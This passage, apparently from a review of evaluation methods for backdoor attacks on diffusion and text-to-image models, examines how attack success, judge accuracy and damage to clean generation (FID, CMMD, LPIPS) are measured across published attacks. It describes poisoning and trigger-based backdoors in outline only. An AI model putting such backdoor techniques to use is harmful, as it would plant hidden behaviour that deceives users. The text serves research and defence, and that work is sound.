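*TooBad* describes an attack that aims to work at much lower poison rates. Before any poisoning, the attack searches for a faint trigger that already pushes a clean model's output towards the target, so the later training has less to change. With a hat as the target on CIFAR-10, the attack had an ASR of 68.4 per cent at a poison rate of 0.2 per cent, with a mean MSE of 0.03 and an SSIM of 0.69. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, the ASR was 93 per cent, the MSE 0.01 and the SSIM 0.91. The three measures are consistent here. At the lower poison rate, the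 SSIM is almost exactly what one would expect if 68 per cent of outputs were good copies and the rest looked nothing like the hat. The paper gives the exact distance that counts as a success only in an appendix.

The two measures are less consistent for NCSN. At a poison rate of 25 per cent, the paper reports an ASR of 69 per cent and a mean MSE of 0.392 for the TooBad attack. If the successful images matched the target almost perfectly, the other 31 per cent would need an average MSE of about 1.26, but MSE cannot exceed 1 for images scaled from 0 to 1. The MSE at a poison rate of 30 per cent is 0.041, so a misplaced decimal point in the 0.392 seems the most likely explanation.

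*TooBad* also reruns the two older attacks, but its results differ greatly from those of Han and colleagues. For the figures below, both papers used CIFAR-10, a hat as the target image, 50 rounds of training and a 5 per cent poison rate.

| Attack | Result in Han and colleagues | Result in *TooBad* |
|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion | ASR 100%, SSIM 0.98 | ASR 16%, SSIM 0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion | ASR 56%, SSIM 0.69 | ASR 38%, SSIM 0.54 |

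The UIBDiffusion rerun must have produced different outputs. A different threshold cannot explain the gap, because SSIM doesn't use one and fell just as sharply. One possible cause is the new trigger that the rerun had to generate. Han and colleagues found that a stronger trigger gives a higher ASR with less training. The rerun averages three runs, but it appears in a paper that promotes a competing attack. Until someone repeats the test with the original trigger, the claim that UIBDiffusion always works at a poison rate of 5 per cent is in doubt.

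*TooBad* replaces the MSE and SSIM of some failed attacks with an "X". According to the paper, those models produced black images with artefacts, which gave misleadingly good scores. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the other two papers, where complete failure on the hat target gave an SSIM of about 0.0004. Readers could have checked it if the paper had printed the scores next to those of a clean model.

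### When the target is a class of images

When the attacker's target is any horse or any handwritten 8, there is no single image to compare the output with. For such targets, Chen and colleagues add a third attack metric, attack precision, to MSE and the classifier's ASR.

Attack precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images of the target class. It adapts an existing measure of image quality. A neural network first turns every image into a list of features. The method then draws a sphere around each real image, with a radius equal to the distance to one of that image's near neighbours. A generated image counts if it falls inside at least one sphere.

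Attack precision detects faults that a classifier misses. With handwritten 8s as the target and the blended Hello Kitty trigger, switching from DDPM to DDIM sampling reduced the ASR only from 99.3 to 97.6 per cent, but attack precision fell from 75.5 to 65.2 per cent. The digits were still recognisable as 8s, but fewer looked like real examples from the dataset. The completely white trigger patch that left a grey mark in the corner also reduced attack precision, from 75.3 to 40.1 per cent under DDPM.

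As with ASR, real photographs provide the baseline. Test photographs of horses had an attack precision of only 73.2 per cent, while the backdoored DDPM model reached 79.0 per cent with the blended trigger. The generated horses scored higher probably because the spheres surround training images, which the model had learned to imitate. Like ASR, attack precision does not measure variety. Chen and colleagues measure variety with a companion score called recall, but they report it only for images generated without the trigger.

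## Judging whether an image shows the attacker's target

Evaluators can use a classifier, a CLIP score, a multimodal language model or human judgement to check whether an image shows a target such as any cat, a watercolour or an extra zebra, but all of these methods produce errors.

A judge can miss a target that is present or report one that is absent. Let $p$ be the true share of triggered images that show the target, $s$ the share of those images that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of the other images that it wrongly accepts. The measured success rate $m$ is then

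$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a backdoor works 60 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of images that show the target ($s$) and 5 per cent of those that don't ($f$). The measured success rate is then 50 per cent. An evaluator who has estimated $s$ and $f$ from a sample labelled by people can calculate the true rate of 60 per cent. The sample has to resemble the images under test, because a judge that easily recognises the cats produced by one attack may miss those produced by another.

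### Classifiers

Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise images altered by BadT2I, their text-triggered attack. These classifiers may have learned features that have little to do with the target, such as any slight blur the attack leaves. They may also do badly on images from other attacks, so they are a poor choice for comparing attacks.

Comparing success rates can be unfair even within one paper. Zhai and colleagues report rates of 88.5 to 98.8 per cent for image patches, 65.8 and 73.0 per cent for replaced objects, and 60.1 to 75.7 per cent for added styles. They conclude that text-to-image models are more vulnerable to the patch attack than to the other two. That may be true, but some of the gap could come from the classifiers used to judge the images, because a patch that always sits in the same corner is much easier to recognise than a watercolour style.

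Such scores also appear in other papers' comparisons. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) compares a success rate of 99.3 per cent for its own attack with 69.4 per cent for BadT2I. The BadT2I figure is exactly the mean of Zhai and colleagues' two results for replaced objects, so it appears to come from their published results rather than a new test. If so, the two rates come from different judges and prompts, and the 30-point gap is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

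With a general classifier, evaluators don't need a separate one for every attack. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of up to 100 per cent for its attack, measured with a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into small squares and processes them together. The network was trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. It scores every category for each image, and the evaluator checks whether the top category matches the target. Anyone with the same weights and images can repeat the test.

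The classifier can assign only ImageNet's fixed categories. These include specific ones such as tabby, Persian cat and Siamese cat but no general category for cats, so the evaluator has to decide which labels count. ImageNet also has no categories for artistic styles or for the number of dogs, so the classifier cannot detect those targets. Because only the top category counts, an image with a cat on a sofa can fail the test if "studio couch" gets the highest score.

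### CLIP scores

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. Training teaches them to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. If $u$ is the vector for image $I$ and $v$ the vector for text $X$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIP}(I,X)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Zhai and colleagues calculate this score twice for each triggered image. The target score uses the text the attacker wanted the model to follow, such as "A cat sits in an opened overturned umbrella", and should be high. The benign score uses the user's text, with the dog still in it, and should be low. The name "benign score" is confusing because other papers measure a CLIP score on images from benign prompts, where a high value is good.

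CLIP cosines can range from -1 to 1, but good matches score far below 1. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CLIP score of 33.12 for an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on ordinary prompts, which presumably means a cosine of about 0.33. A target score of 0.28 is therefore hard to interpret without a reference value. Zhai and colleagues provided one by giving the target text directly to a clean model and scoring its images, and no backdoor could be expected to score much higher than that.

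Long captions make the score less sensitive to the target. The two umbrella sentences differ by one word, so an image with an umbrella and the wrong animal would still match most of the target text. Comparing the image with just "a cat" and "a dog" tests the replacement more directly, although it ignores the umbrella.

Lyu and colleagues divide the similarity to the target description by the similarity to the original one. They call this the semantic manipulation index:

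$$\text{SMI}=\frac{\text{CLIP}(I,X_{\text{target}})}{\text{CLIP}(I,X_{\text{source}})+10^{-5}} .$$

The small constant prevents division by zero. A value above 1 means that the image matches the target better than the source. The index is useful for a single image, but its average is a poor substitute for a success rate. In one version of Lyu and colleagues' attack, an adapter that appears to add a cyberpunk style makes the model produce unsafe images when the trigger is present. The attack succeeded in 86.1 per cent of tests for violence, with an average index of 1.34. For horror, it succeeded in only 75.1 per cent, but the average index was slightly higher, at 1.37.

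To calculate a success rate from CLIP scores, an evaluator chooses a cut-off $\tau$ and counts an image as a success if its score is higher. *Awakening the Hydra* sets $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of scores from clean generations, so a quarter of the images used to set the cut-off should fall below it, even if they all show what the prompt asked for. But in the paper's results, between 94.4 and 95.9 per cent of the clean model's images pass, depending on the dataset, rather than the expected 75 per cent or so. The cut-off may have come from a broader set that included images from damaged models, which would lower it and make it easier for an attack to count as successful.

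### Asking yes-or-no questions

A multimodal language model can judge all the target types that the ImageNet classifier can't, because the evaluator can ask it any question, such as "Is this a watercolour?" Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o this way, and also check whether the image still reflects the rest of the prompt.

In the example of three black dogs running on the beach, GPT-4o extracts the items to check and then answers a question about each one. The evaluator counts the yes answers. If the backdoor replaces dogs with cats, the question about the target is whether the image contains a cat. The preservation questions cover only the beach, since they leave out the dogs and their number and colour.

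Let $a_i$ be 1 if the judge finds the target in triggered image $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $b_{ik}$ be 1 if it finds the $k$-th of the $K_i$ other items. Over $N$ triggered images, one can write the attack success rate and the preservation rate as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i, \qquad
\text{PSR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}b_{ik}.$$

Clean accuracy applies the same kind of count to images from prompts without the trigger. This count doesn't need to leave anything out, so it includes the dogs.

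For the beach prompt $K_i$ is 1, so each image's score is all or nothing and the average is noisy. With four independent questions per image, the evaluator would need only about a quarter as many images for the same precision. The score is also crude, because an image of one ginger cat on a beach would get full marks for both success and preservation, even though an attacker who wanted to change only the species would want three black cats.

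The number of questions also depends on the target type. If the backdoor adds a zebra instead of replacing the dogs, the questions about the dogs, their number and their colour apply again. A missing beach then lowers the image's score by 25 points instead of 100, so preservation rates for different target types are not directly comparable.

Pooling the questions instead of averaging over images also changes the result. Suppose one image fails its only question and another passes all four of its own. Averaging the two images' scores gives 50 per cent, while pooling the questions gives 80 per cent, because four of the five answers were yes.

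A high preservation rate can also mean that the backdoor did nothing. If the trigger has no effect and the model draws three black dogs on a beach, the preservation rate is 100 per cent and the success rate is zero. The attacker usually wants an image that passes both tests. The two averages don't show exactly how often that happens, but they do limit the possible range. Suppose for simplicity that each image keeps either all of the other content or none of it. EvilEdit's success rate of 61.1 per cent and preservation rate of about 85 per cent then imply that between 46 and 61 per cent of its images passed both tests. For RickRolling, with rates of 96.8 and 5.5 per cent, the range is 2 to 5.5 per cent. An evaluator who has the answers for each image can count those that pass both.

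Even a clean model leaves out some of what a prompt describes, so a preservation rate of 85 per cent doesn't mean the backdoor removed the other 15 per cent. A fairer baseline would be to give a clean model the attacker's version of the prompt, with cats in place of dogs, and ask the same questions about its images.

The wording of the target question can also affect the result. One of Zhai and colleagues' backdoors replaces a motorbike with a bicycle, which they label "bike". The question "Is there a bike in this image?" could get a yes for an ordinary motorbike, so the attack would appear to succeed even if it had no effect. If a backdoor is meant to replace a dog with a cat, the answer to "Is there a cat?" is yes even if the image also contains the dog. For a replacement, the evaluator should also ask whether the original object is gone.

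Lyu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify whether each image belonged to the target class. Some of their target classes overlap, such as horror, gore and violence, so the results depend on where the model sets the boundaries between them. A commercial model may also refuse to assess violent or sexual images. Counting refusals as failures understates the attack's success rate, and excluding those images could bias it in either direction.

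### Why the vision transformer and GPT-4o disagree

Lin and colleagues used both judges to score several attacks that turn dogs into cats. The last column of the table shows the vision transformer's rate divided by GPT-4o's.

| Attack | Vision transformer | GPT-4o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 0.99 |
| DreamBooth attack | 43.3% | 51.3% | 0.84 |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 0.62 |
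| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 0.61 |

One explanation is that GPT-4o only has to recognise a cat, whereas the vision transformer has to choose among 1,000 narrow categories. The transformer may classify a cat as another animal if the cat doesn't look much like any of the listed breeds.

This probably accounts for some of the missing cats, but it doesn't explain why the ratio varies so much. Every case had the same target, a cat, and the same list of accepted labels. If the list were the main problem, it should have excluded many of RickRolling's cats too, unless they happened to look much more like the listed breeds.

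The difference more likely comes from the rest of the picture. RickRolling discards almost all of the original scene, so the classifier may find little besides the cat to label. EvilEdit keeps most of the scene, so the top label may go to a bench or an umbrella instead. If so, preserving the prompt's other content lowers an attack's score under the vision transformer but raises its preservation rate. An evaluator could test this by cropping the images to the animal and running the classifier again.

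GPT-4o could also count too many images as cats. Zhai and colleagues found that the trigger in their dog-to-cat attack acts mainly on the nose, whiskers and ears, the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. A weak backdoor might therefore produce an animal with a dog's body and a cat's ears, which GPT-4o might accept as a cat while the vision transformer labels it as a breed of dog. Someone has to look at such images to decide which judge is right, because the two percentages don't show this.

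### Checking the judges against people

People can judge any kind of target, but they are slow and don't always agree. An annotator who knows what the attacker wanted may also accept a faint resemblance. Mixing in images from a clean model, without telling the annotators which ones they are, would show how often this happens. Some attack papers supplement automatic scores with human judgments. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, adds a human evaluation to its claim of a success rate above 90 per cent with ten poisoned samples.

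*Awakening the Hydra*, from May 2026, reports success rates for six attacks, both as judged by people and as measured with CLIP. On prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, the largest gap between the two rates is 8.4 points. It occurs for EvilEdit with 250 concept pairs, where the success rate was 38.6 per cent according to people and 30.2 per cent according to CLIP. For a single sample of 100 images, the 95 per cent interval around the human figure runs from about 30 to 48 per cent, so chance could explain the gap.

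The annotators and CLIP agree much less on clean images. After the BAGM attack had planted 500 concept pairs, the annotators accepted 77.2 per cent of the clean images for MS-COCO captions, but only 34.2 per cent passed the CLIP cut-off. For RickRolling, the figures were 81.7 and 75.0 per cent. The gap between the two attacks was therefore less than 5 points by human judgement but more than 40 by CLIP. A CLIP cut-off that works for recognising targets may be a bad test of whether a model still follows ordinary captions.

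This human check also has weaknesses. With one annotator per image, there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed. A sample of 100 images can cover at most 100 of the 500 concept pairs. The results for EvilEdit are also oddly identical on all three datasets, down to the last decimal. EvilEdit needs no training images, so the backdoored model may well be the same each time, but different test prompts should still have changed the scores.

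*PEPPER*, published in November 2025, uses a stronger design for checking judges. Three annotators looked at each of 200 images, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. CLIP agreed with the vote on 99.0 per cent of the images and GPT-4o on 98.5 per cent. *PEPPER* concludes that both are reliable judges for this task.

However, all 200 images came from models running with the paper's own defence, which rewrites prompts and removes most of the targets. Attack success rates under the defence, as judged by GPT-4o, average about 10 per cent across the nine triggers. If the sample was spread evenly over the triggers, only about 20 images showed the target, roughly three-quarters of them from a single trigger, "latte coffee". A judge that always answered no would then have agreed with people nearly 90 per cent of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the judges rarely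 report a target where there is none, but much weaker evidence of how many real targets they miss.

In the validation sample, CLIP and GPT-4o disagreed on at most five images, or 2.5 per cent. Their results differed more for one of the attacks that the paper tested without the defence. This attack uses Textual Inversion, a method that teaches a model a new word. With "[V]" as the trigger and long prompts, its success rate was 21 per cent according to CLIP and 42 per cent according to GPT-4o. If both scored the same images, they disagreed on at least 21 per cent of them. The averages over all nine triggers are close, at 40 per cent for CLIP and 42 per cent for GPT-4o, because CLIP gave higher rates than GPT-4o for some attacks and lower rates for others.

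Poor image quality may widen the gap. *PEPPER* tested an older defence that scrambles characters in the prompt and badly damages the images. CLIP still detected the target in 63 per cent of these images, and GPT-4o in 32 per cent.

A large gap between the two judges' success rates doesn't always reflect a difference in judgement. With short prompts and the trigger "beautiful car", the Textual Inversion attack had a success rate of 100 per cent, as measured by both CLIP and GPT-4o. With UFID, a defence that only detects and rejects suspicious prompts, the rate fell to 82 per cent under CLIP but to zero under GPT-4o. A filter doesn't alter the images it lets through, so nearly all of them should still have shown the target to both judges. The gap seems more likely to come from separate runs or an error in the table than from a disagreement about what the images showed.

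A better check would sample the judge's yeses and noes separately for each attack. Suppose GPT-4o accepts 40 per cent of an attack's images. People then look at 100 images that it accepted and 100 that it rejected, and find the target in 95 and 10 of them. The estimated success rate is

$$0.40\times0.95+0.60\times0.10=0.44 .$$

This takes 200 images per attack, as many as *PEPPER* used across all its attacks, but it measures both kinds of mistake where they affect the result.

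### When the judge belongs to a company

OpenAI and Google run GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their own servers. Either company can change the model behind a name or withdraw it, and nobody outside the company can restore the old version. Even someone who has the backdoored model, the prompts and the seeds then can't exactly reproduce a published success rate that depended on the old version.

Researchers also can no longer add a new attack to an old table on equal terms. If they score the new attack with a newer model and copy the older attacks' rates from the benchmark, the rates come from different judges, as seems to have happened in the comparison between 99.3 and 69.4 per cent. Others can use saved answers from the old judge to check the original count, but not to score new images.

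Saving the generated images solves more of the problem, because a new judge can then score images from old and new attacks together. Lyu and colleagues generated 15,000 triggered images for their main test, 5,000 for each of three targets, which is few enough to store. An evaluator can also score everything with a second judge whose weights are public, as Lin and colleagues did with the vision transformer. That judge may be less accurate, but other researchers can still run it when the commercial one is no longer available.

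## Measuring damage to normal generation

A backdoored model also has to work well without the trigger, or nobody would keep using it. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), who introduced BadDiffusion in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, describe a user who downloads a model, measures its image quality and accepts it if the score is at least as good as the publisher claimed. One score they suggest is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. Lin and colleagues list seven backdoor papers that use it.

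### How FID compares two sets of images

FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of reference images, usually real photographs. Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. For each set, the evaluator calculates the mean of every feature and a covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With $r$ for the reference images and $g$ for the generated ones, *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in this form:

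$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is closer. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$ in the reference images and $\mathcal N(0.5,1.2^2)$ in the generated ones. The distance is then $0.5^2+0.2^2=0.25+0.04=0.29$.

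Different faults can produce the same score. Moving every output by half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.25, and so does halving the spread, which would mean the model had lost much of its variety. To measure image quality and variety separately, an evaluator can add the precision and recall scores that Chen and colleagues used for TrojDiff.

### Why rare misfires barely change it

Suppose a backdoored model produces the attacker's target in 1 per cent of its images even though nobody has used the trigger. In the one-feature case, let 99 per cent of the outputs follow $\mathcal N(0,1)$, exactly like the reference images, and let the other 1 per cent lie around a point five standard deviations away. The overall mean rises by only 0.05. The variance rises to $1+0.01\times0.99\times25=1.2475$, which makes the standard deviation about 1.117. The distance is

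$$0.05^2+0.117^2\approx0.016 .$$

Moving every output by an eighth of a standard deviation would produce the same distance. The distance shrinks roughly with the square of the misfire rate, so if misfires become ten times rarer, it falls about ninetyfold, to 0.00018.

This is a toy case, and a real misfire could shift some of the 2,048 features by much more than five standard deviations. Even so, FID is a poor way to look for misfires when counting them directly is easy. An evaluator who has already generated 10,000 images for the FID can have a judge check them for the target, which the judge should find in about 100 images if the misfire rate is 1 per cent. This count covers only ordinary inputs, so inputs that resemble the trigger need a separate test.

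### What must match before two FIDs are comparable

FID overestimates the true distance when the samples are small. If 100 generated and 100 reference images have a single feature that follows the same $\mathcal N(0,1)$ distribution, the true distance is zero. But the two sample means differ by chance, and the expected squared difference is $1/100+1/100=0.02$. That alone is more than the 0.016 from the misfires, and with 2,048 features such errors add up.

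Generating equal numbers of images from two models doesn't fully solve the problem of bias in the FID. As *TRIG* (2026) recounts, Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 that the bias also depends on the model, so it can affect which of two models gets the better score. Their corrected version calculates the FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinitely large sample. Chou et al. and Lin et al. each generated 10,000 images, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores based on 50,000.

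The choice of reference set can matter just as much. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their DDPM against the CIFAR-10 training images and 5.24 against the test images. The test set is smaller, which may account for part of the difference.

The effect of resizing on FID is easier to overlook. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so evaluators have to enlarge CIFAR-10 images and shrink those from Stable Diffusion. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu found that flawed resizing methods and image compression change the features, and therefore the FID. They published the clean-fid library to standardise these steps. *MMoT* (2023) describes it as more suitable for benchmarking than earlier implementations, and Lin and colleagues used clean-fid's default settings.

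The sampler changes FID even when the weights stay the same. The clean CIFAR-10 model in Chou and colleagues' tests had an FID of 14.83 with the standard DDPM sampler, 16.3 with 50 DDIM steps and 13.0 with 20 steps of DPM-Solver. A backdoored model and a clean model tested with different samplers could therefore differ by about three points even if the backdoor did no damage.

For a text-to-image model, the prompts have to match the reference images too. Prompts about dogs will produce a high FID against photographs of kitchens, however good the generated images are. These requirements make it risky to take a clean model's score from another paper. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, measured an FID of 17.98 for a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Lin and colleagues measured 17.67 for the same model with an EvilEdit backdoor. This difference does not show that EvilEdit improved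 the model.

### Whether CMMD should replace FID

Some critics of FID object to the network that supplies its features. According to *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found in 2022 that patterns resembling ImageNet classes strongly influence the score. They proposed using CLIP's image features instead, and Stein and colleagues later suggested those of DINOv2, another image network. The choice of features can reverse a ranking. In a comparison of image generators in *BRICS* (2023), Projected GAN had the best FID of all the methods but the worst score with CLIP features.

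CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces both the features and the formula. It uses CLIP features and a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. Write $S_{rr}$ for the average similarity between two different reference images, $S_{gg}$ for that between two different generated images, and $S_{rg}$ for that between a reference image and a generated one. In this notation, the estimate in *AtteConDA* (2026) is

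$$\text{CMMD}^2=S_{rr}+S_{gg}-2S_{rg}.$$

A kernel function scores the similarity of two images' feature vectors, giving 1 for identical vectors and falling towards 0 as they move apart. If the two sets of images come from the same distribution, the distance computed from these scores is zero on average at any sample size, so it avoids the bias that affects FID. The formula also doesn't treat the features as Gaussian.

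According to *M3-Score* (2026), Jayasumana and colleagues showed that FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even give images a better score after distortion, while CMMD behaved consistently. *M3-Score* accepts this argument but adds that CLIP learned from natural images and lacks the knowledge to assess anatomy in medical scans. FID is still the most frequently reported measure in that field. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on faster sampling, calls FID ubiquitous and reports CMMD next to it. The objections to FID are therefore well known, but researchers have added CMMD to it rather than replacing it. Reporting both is not yet standard in backdoor research, since Lin and colleagues' benchmark includes FID but not CMMD.

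Switching to CMMD would not solve the problem of rare misfires. If a share $p$ of the outputs are misfires and the rest match the reference distribution, the expected value of the expression above is exactly $p^2$ times its value for a model that produces only misfires, so a misfire rate of 1 per cent gives one ten-thousandth of that value.

### When a backdoored model scores better than a clean one

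Chou and colleagues took a clean DDPM released by Google and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on a mixture of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images. At every poison rate from 5 to 30 per cent, and with all ten combinations of trigger and target, the backdoored model had a lower FID than the original. The table shows three of the combinations. "Corner" is the paper's name for one target image.

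| Poison rate | Grey box trigger, Corner target | Grey box trigger, hat target | Stop sign trigger, hat target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 14.83 | 14.83 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 9.92 | 8.53 | 8.32 |
| 30% | 14.78 | 9.14 | 7.77 |
| 50% | 20.10 | 10.25 | 7.77 |
| 90% | 55.42 | 19.09 | 7.77 |

The backdoored model's improvement at normal generation more likely came from the extra training on clean images than from learning to draw a hat. Clean images made up 95 per cent of the data at the lowest poison rate. The original model also had room to improve, as its FID of 14.83 was far above the 3.17 that Ho and colleagues reported, although they used more images.

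The scores during training fit this explanation. With the grey box trigger, the hat target and a poison rate of 5 per cent, the FID was 16.85 after 10 epochs, worse than the original model's, and then fell steadily to 8.65 after 50 epochs.

Models trained from scratch suggest the opposite conclusion. After 400 epochs with the grey box trigger and a poison rate of 5 per cent, Chou and colleagues measured FIDs of about 18 for both the hat and the Corner target. These are higher than 14.83, so BadDiffusion seems to damage the model. The right baseline would be a clean model trained from scratch for the same 400 epochs, which their table does not include.

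For a fine-tuned backdoor, the control is a copy of the original model fine-tuned equally long on clean images, with the same learning rate, batch size and trainable layers. At high poison rates, it matters whether "equally long" means the same number of training steps or the same number of clean images. If half of the samples are poisoned, a control trained for the same number of steps sees twice as many clean images as the backdoored model. Matching the steps measures the full effect of replacing clean samples with poisoned ones, whereas matching the number of clean images measures only the effect of adding poisoned samples.

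Chou and colleagues ran a control, fine-tuning the model for 50 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the result is unclear. They report an FID of about 28.59 and call this better than the original model, although it is almost twice the original's 14.83. If the number is correct, clean fine-tuning made the model much worse, and mixing in poisoned samples somehow prevented this. A misprint for something like 8.59 seems more likely, especially as they also describe the backdoored models' scores as competitive with the control's.

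The right value matters for interpreting the table. If the control scored 8.59, the stop sign backdoor did no measurable harm. The grey box backdoor with the Corner target and a 30 per cent poison rate had an FID of 14.78. That is about six points worse than the control, but it appears harmless when compared with the original model's 14.83.

The same question arises for Stable Diffusion. Wu and colleagues' attack fine-tunes only a few layers of the U-Net, and they report these FIDs before and after:

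| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 17.98 | 18.78 | +0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 24.74 | 22.23 | −2.51 |
| Realistic Vision 4.0 | 19.97 | 19.37 | −0.60 |

Two of the three scores improved. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MS-COCO images and captions for five epochs. If the reference images also came from MS-COCO, this training would have moved the outputs closer to them with or without a backdoor. A clean model fine-tuned the same way might have improved more, which would mean the backdoor did some damage that the table doesn't show.

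The two smaller changes may be little more than noise. Chou and colleagues report some settings twice, apparently from separate runs, and the paired FIDs differ by up to 0.6. Their models and dataset were different, so this is only a rough guide. The result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still informative because Wu and colleagues compare it with an attack that trained the whole U-Net at the same poison rate and raised the FID by 73.4 per cent.

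EvilEdit and similar attacks edit the weights without training, so evaluating them doesn't require the fine-tuning control. The original model is the right baseline.

### Checking individual prompts

A text-to-image model could have a good FID even if its images don't match their prompts. If it swapped the images for two prompts, the set of images would be unchanged, and so would the FID. Evaluators therefore also check whether each image matches its prompt.

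One way to measure damage to normal generation is to average the CLIP score between clean prompts and their images. Lin and colleagues do this for 1,000 MS-COCO captions. *Tuning Just Enough*, which studies backdoors in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, uses only 50. It reports a CLIP score of 15.03 and an FID of 24.46 for the clean model, and CLIP scores between 14.77 and 15.72 and FIDs between 24.29 and 25.99 for the backdoored models.

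Most of the backdoored models thus score slightly higher than the clean model on following clean prompts. But if we assume that scores vary from caption to caption with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over 50 captions has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{50}\approx0.42$, compared with under 0.1 for 1,000 captions. The clean score of 15.03 is also less than half of the 33.12 that Lyu and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the two papers must be using different CLIP models, scales or kinds of caption. The FIDs are based on 10,000 captions and are better evidence that these attacks do little harm.

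An image can have a high CLIP score and still look bad. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* also reports ImageReward, a score from a model trained on human preferences, and cites experiments in which ImageReward matched human rankings more closely than FID or CLIP did.

Clean accuracy, the share of yes answers when GPT-4o checks each item in a clean prompt, is easier to interpret than a CLIP score. Lin and colleagues also calculate a version with the vision transformer, which counts an image as correct if the top ImageNet label fits the object in the prompt. These are their results for the attacks that turn dogs into cats, all without the trigger:

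| Attack | CLIP score | Accuracy (GPT-4o) | Accuracy (vision transformer) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 27.02 | 83.41% | 52.40% | 19.25 | 0.1745 |
| BadT2I | 27.30 | 83.94% | 54.00% | 17.95 | 0.2133 |
| Textual Inversion attack | 27.36 | 84.27% | 51.70% | 18.44 | 0.0055 |
| DreamBooth attack | 24.37 | 70.87% | 48.50% | 38.25 | 0.5877 |
| EvilEdit | 27.32 | 83.01% | 49.20% | 17.67 | 0.1783 |

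The DreamBooth attack clearly damages the model by every measure except the vision transformer's accuracy, which is less than a point lower for DreamBooth than for EvilEdit. The gap is 12 points when measured with GPT-4o. The transformer rejects about half of the images for every attack, so it has little power to detect real damage.

### What LPIPS adds

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two individual images. To measure clean utility, the evaluator gives the clean and the backdoored model the same prompt and the same starting noise. If the backdoor has changed nothing, the two images should be identical. A neural network processes both, and LPIPS adds up the differences between their features at several layers. *AtteConDA* writes it as

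$$d(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat\phi_l(x)-\hat\phi_l(y)\big)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat\phi_l$ are the normalised features at layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid, and the weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts. Despite the word "similarity" in its name, a higher score means a bigger difference.

In the table, FID separates the DreamBooth attack from the other four but hardly distinguishes those four, which score between 17.67 and 19.25. Their LPIPS scores range from 0.0055 to 0.2133. The lowest and highest LPIPS scores in the table both come from attacks that misuse personalisation methods. Textual Inversion scores lowest because it learns a vector for a new word and leaves the rest of the model alone, so a prompt without that word should give almost the same picture as before. DreamBooth scores highest because it retrains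 the network itself, which can alter the images for every prompt.

Lin and colleagues' results don't include a clean model. But the near-zero LPIPS means that the model with the Textual Inversion backdoor draws nearly the same pictures as the clean one, so its scores can serve as a rough baseline, provided the settings were the same. The clean FID would then be about 18.4. By that estimate, RickRolling raised the FID by 0.8, BadT2I lowered it by 0.5, and EvilEdit lowered it by 0.8. The DreamBooth attack raised it by almost 20 and lowered accuracy by 13 points.

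LPIPS measures change, which isn't always damage. BadT2I has the second-highest LPIPS but a slightly better FID than the estimated baseline, so its pictures are different without being noticeably worse. The equally fine-tuned clean model is a useful control here too, because comparing it with the original shows how much LPIPS to expect from training alone. Comparing two images that the clean model makes from the same prompt with different seeds gives an upper reference point. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, both models need the same noise every time, or LPIPS will also measure random differences.

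An average LPIPS can also hide rare misfires. If each misfire scored 0.7 and all other pairs were identical, misfires on about 0.8 per cent of prompts would give a mean of only 0.0055. But unlike FID, LPIPS gives a separate score for each prompt, so the evaluator can sort the pairs by score and look first at the most different ones, where any misfires should be.

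## Testing whether only the trigger activates the backdoor

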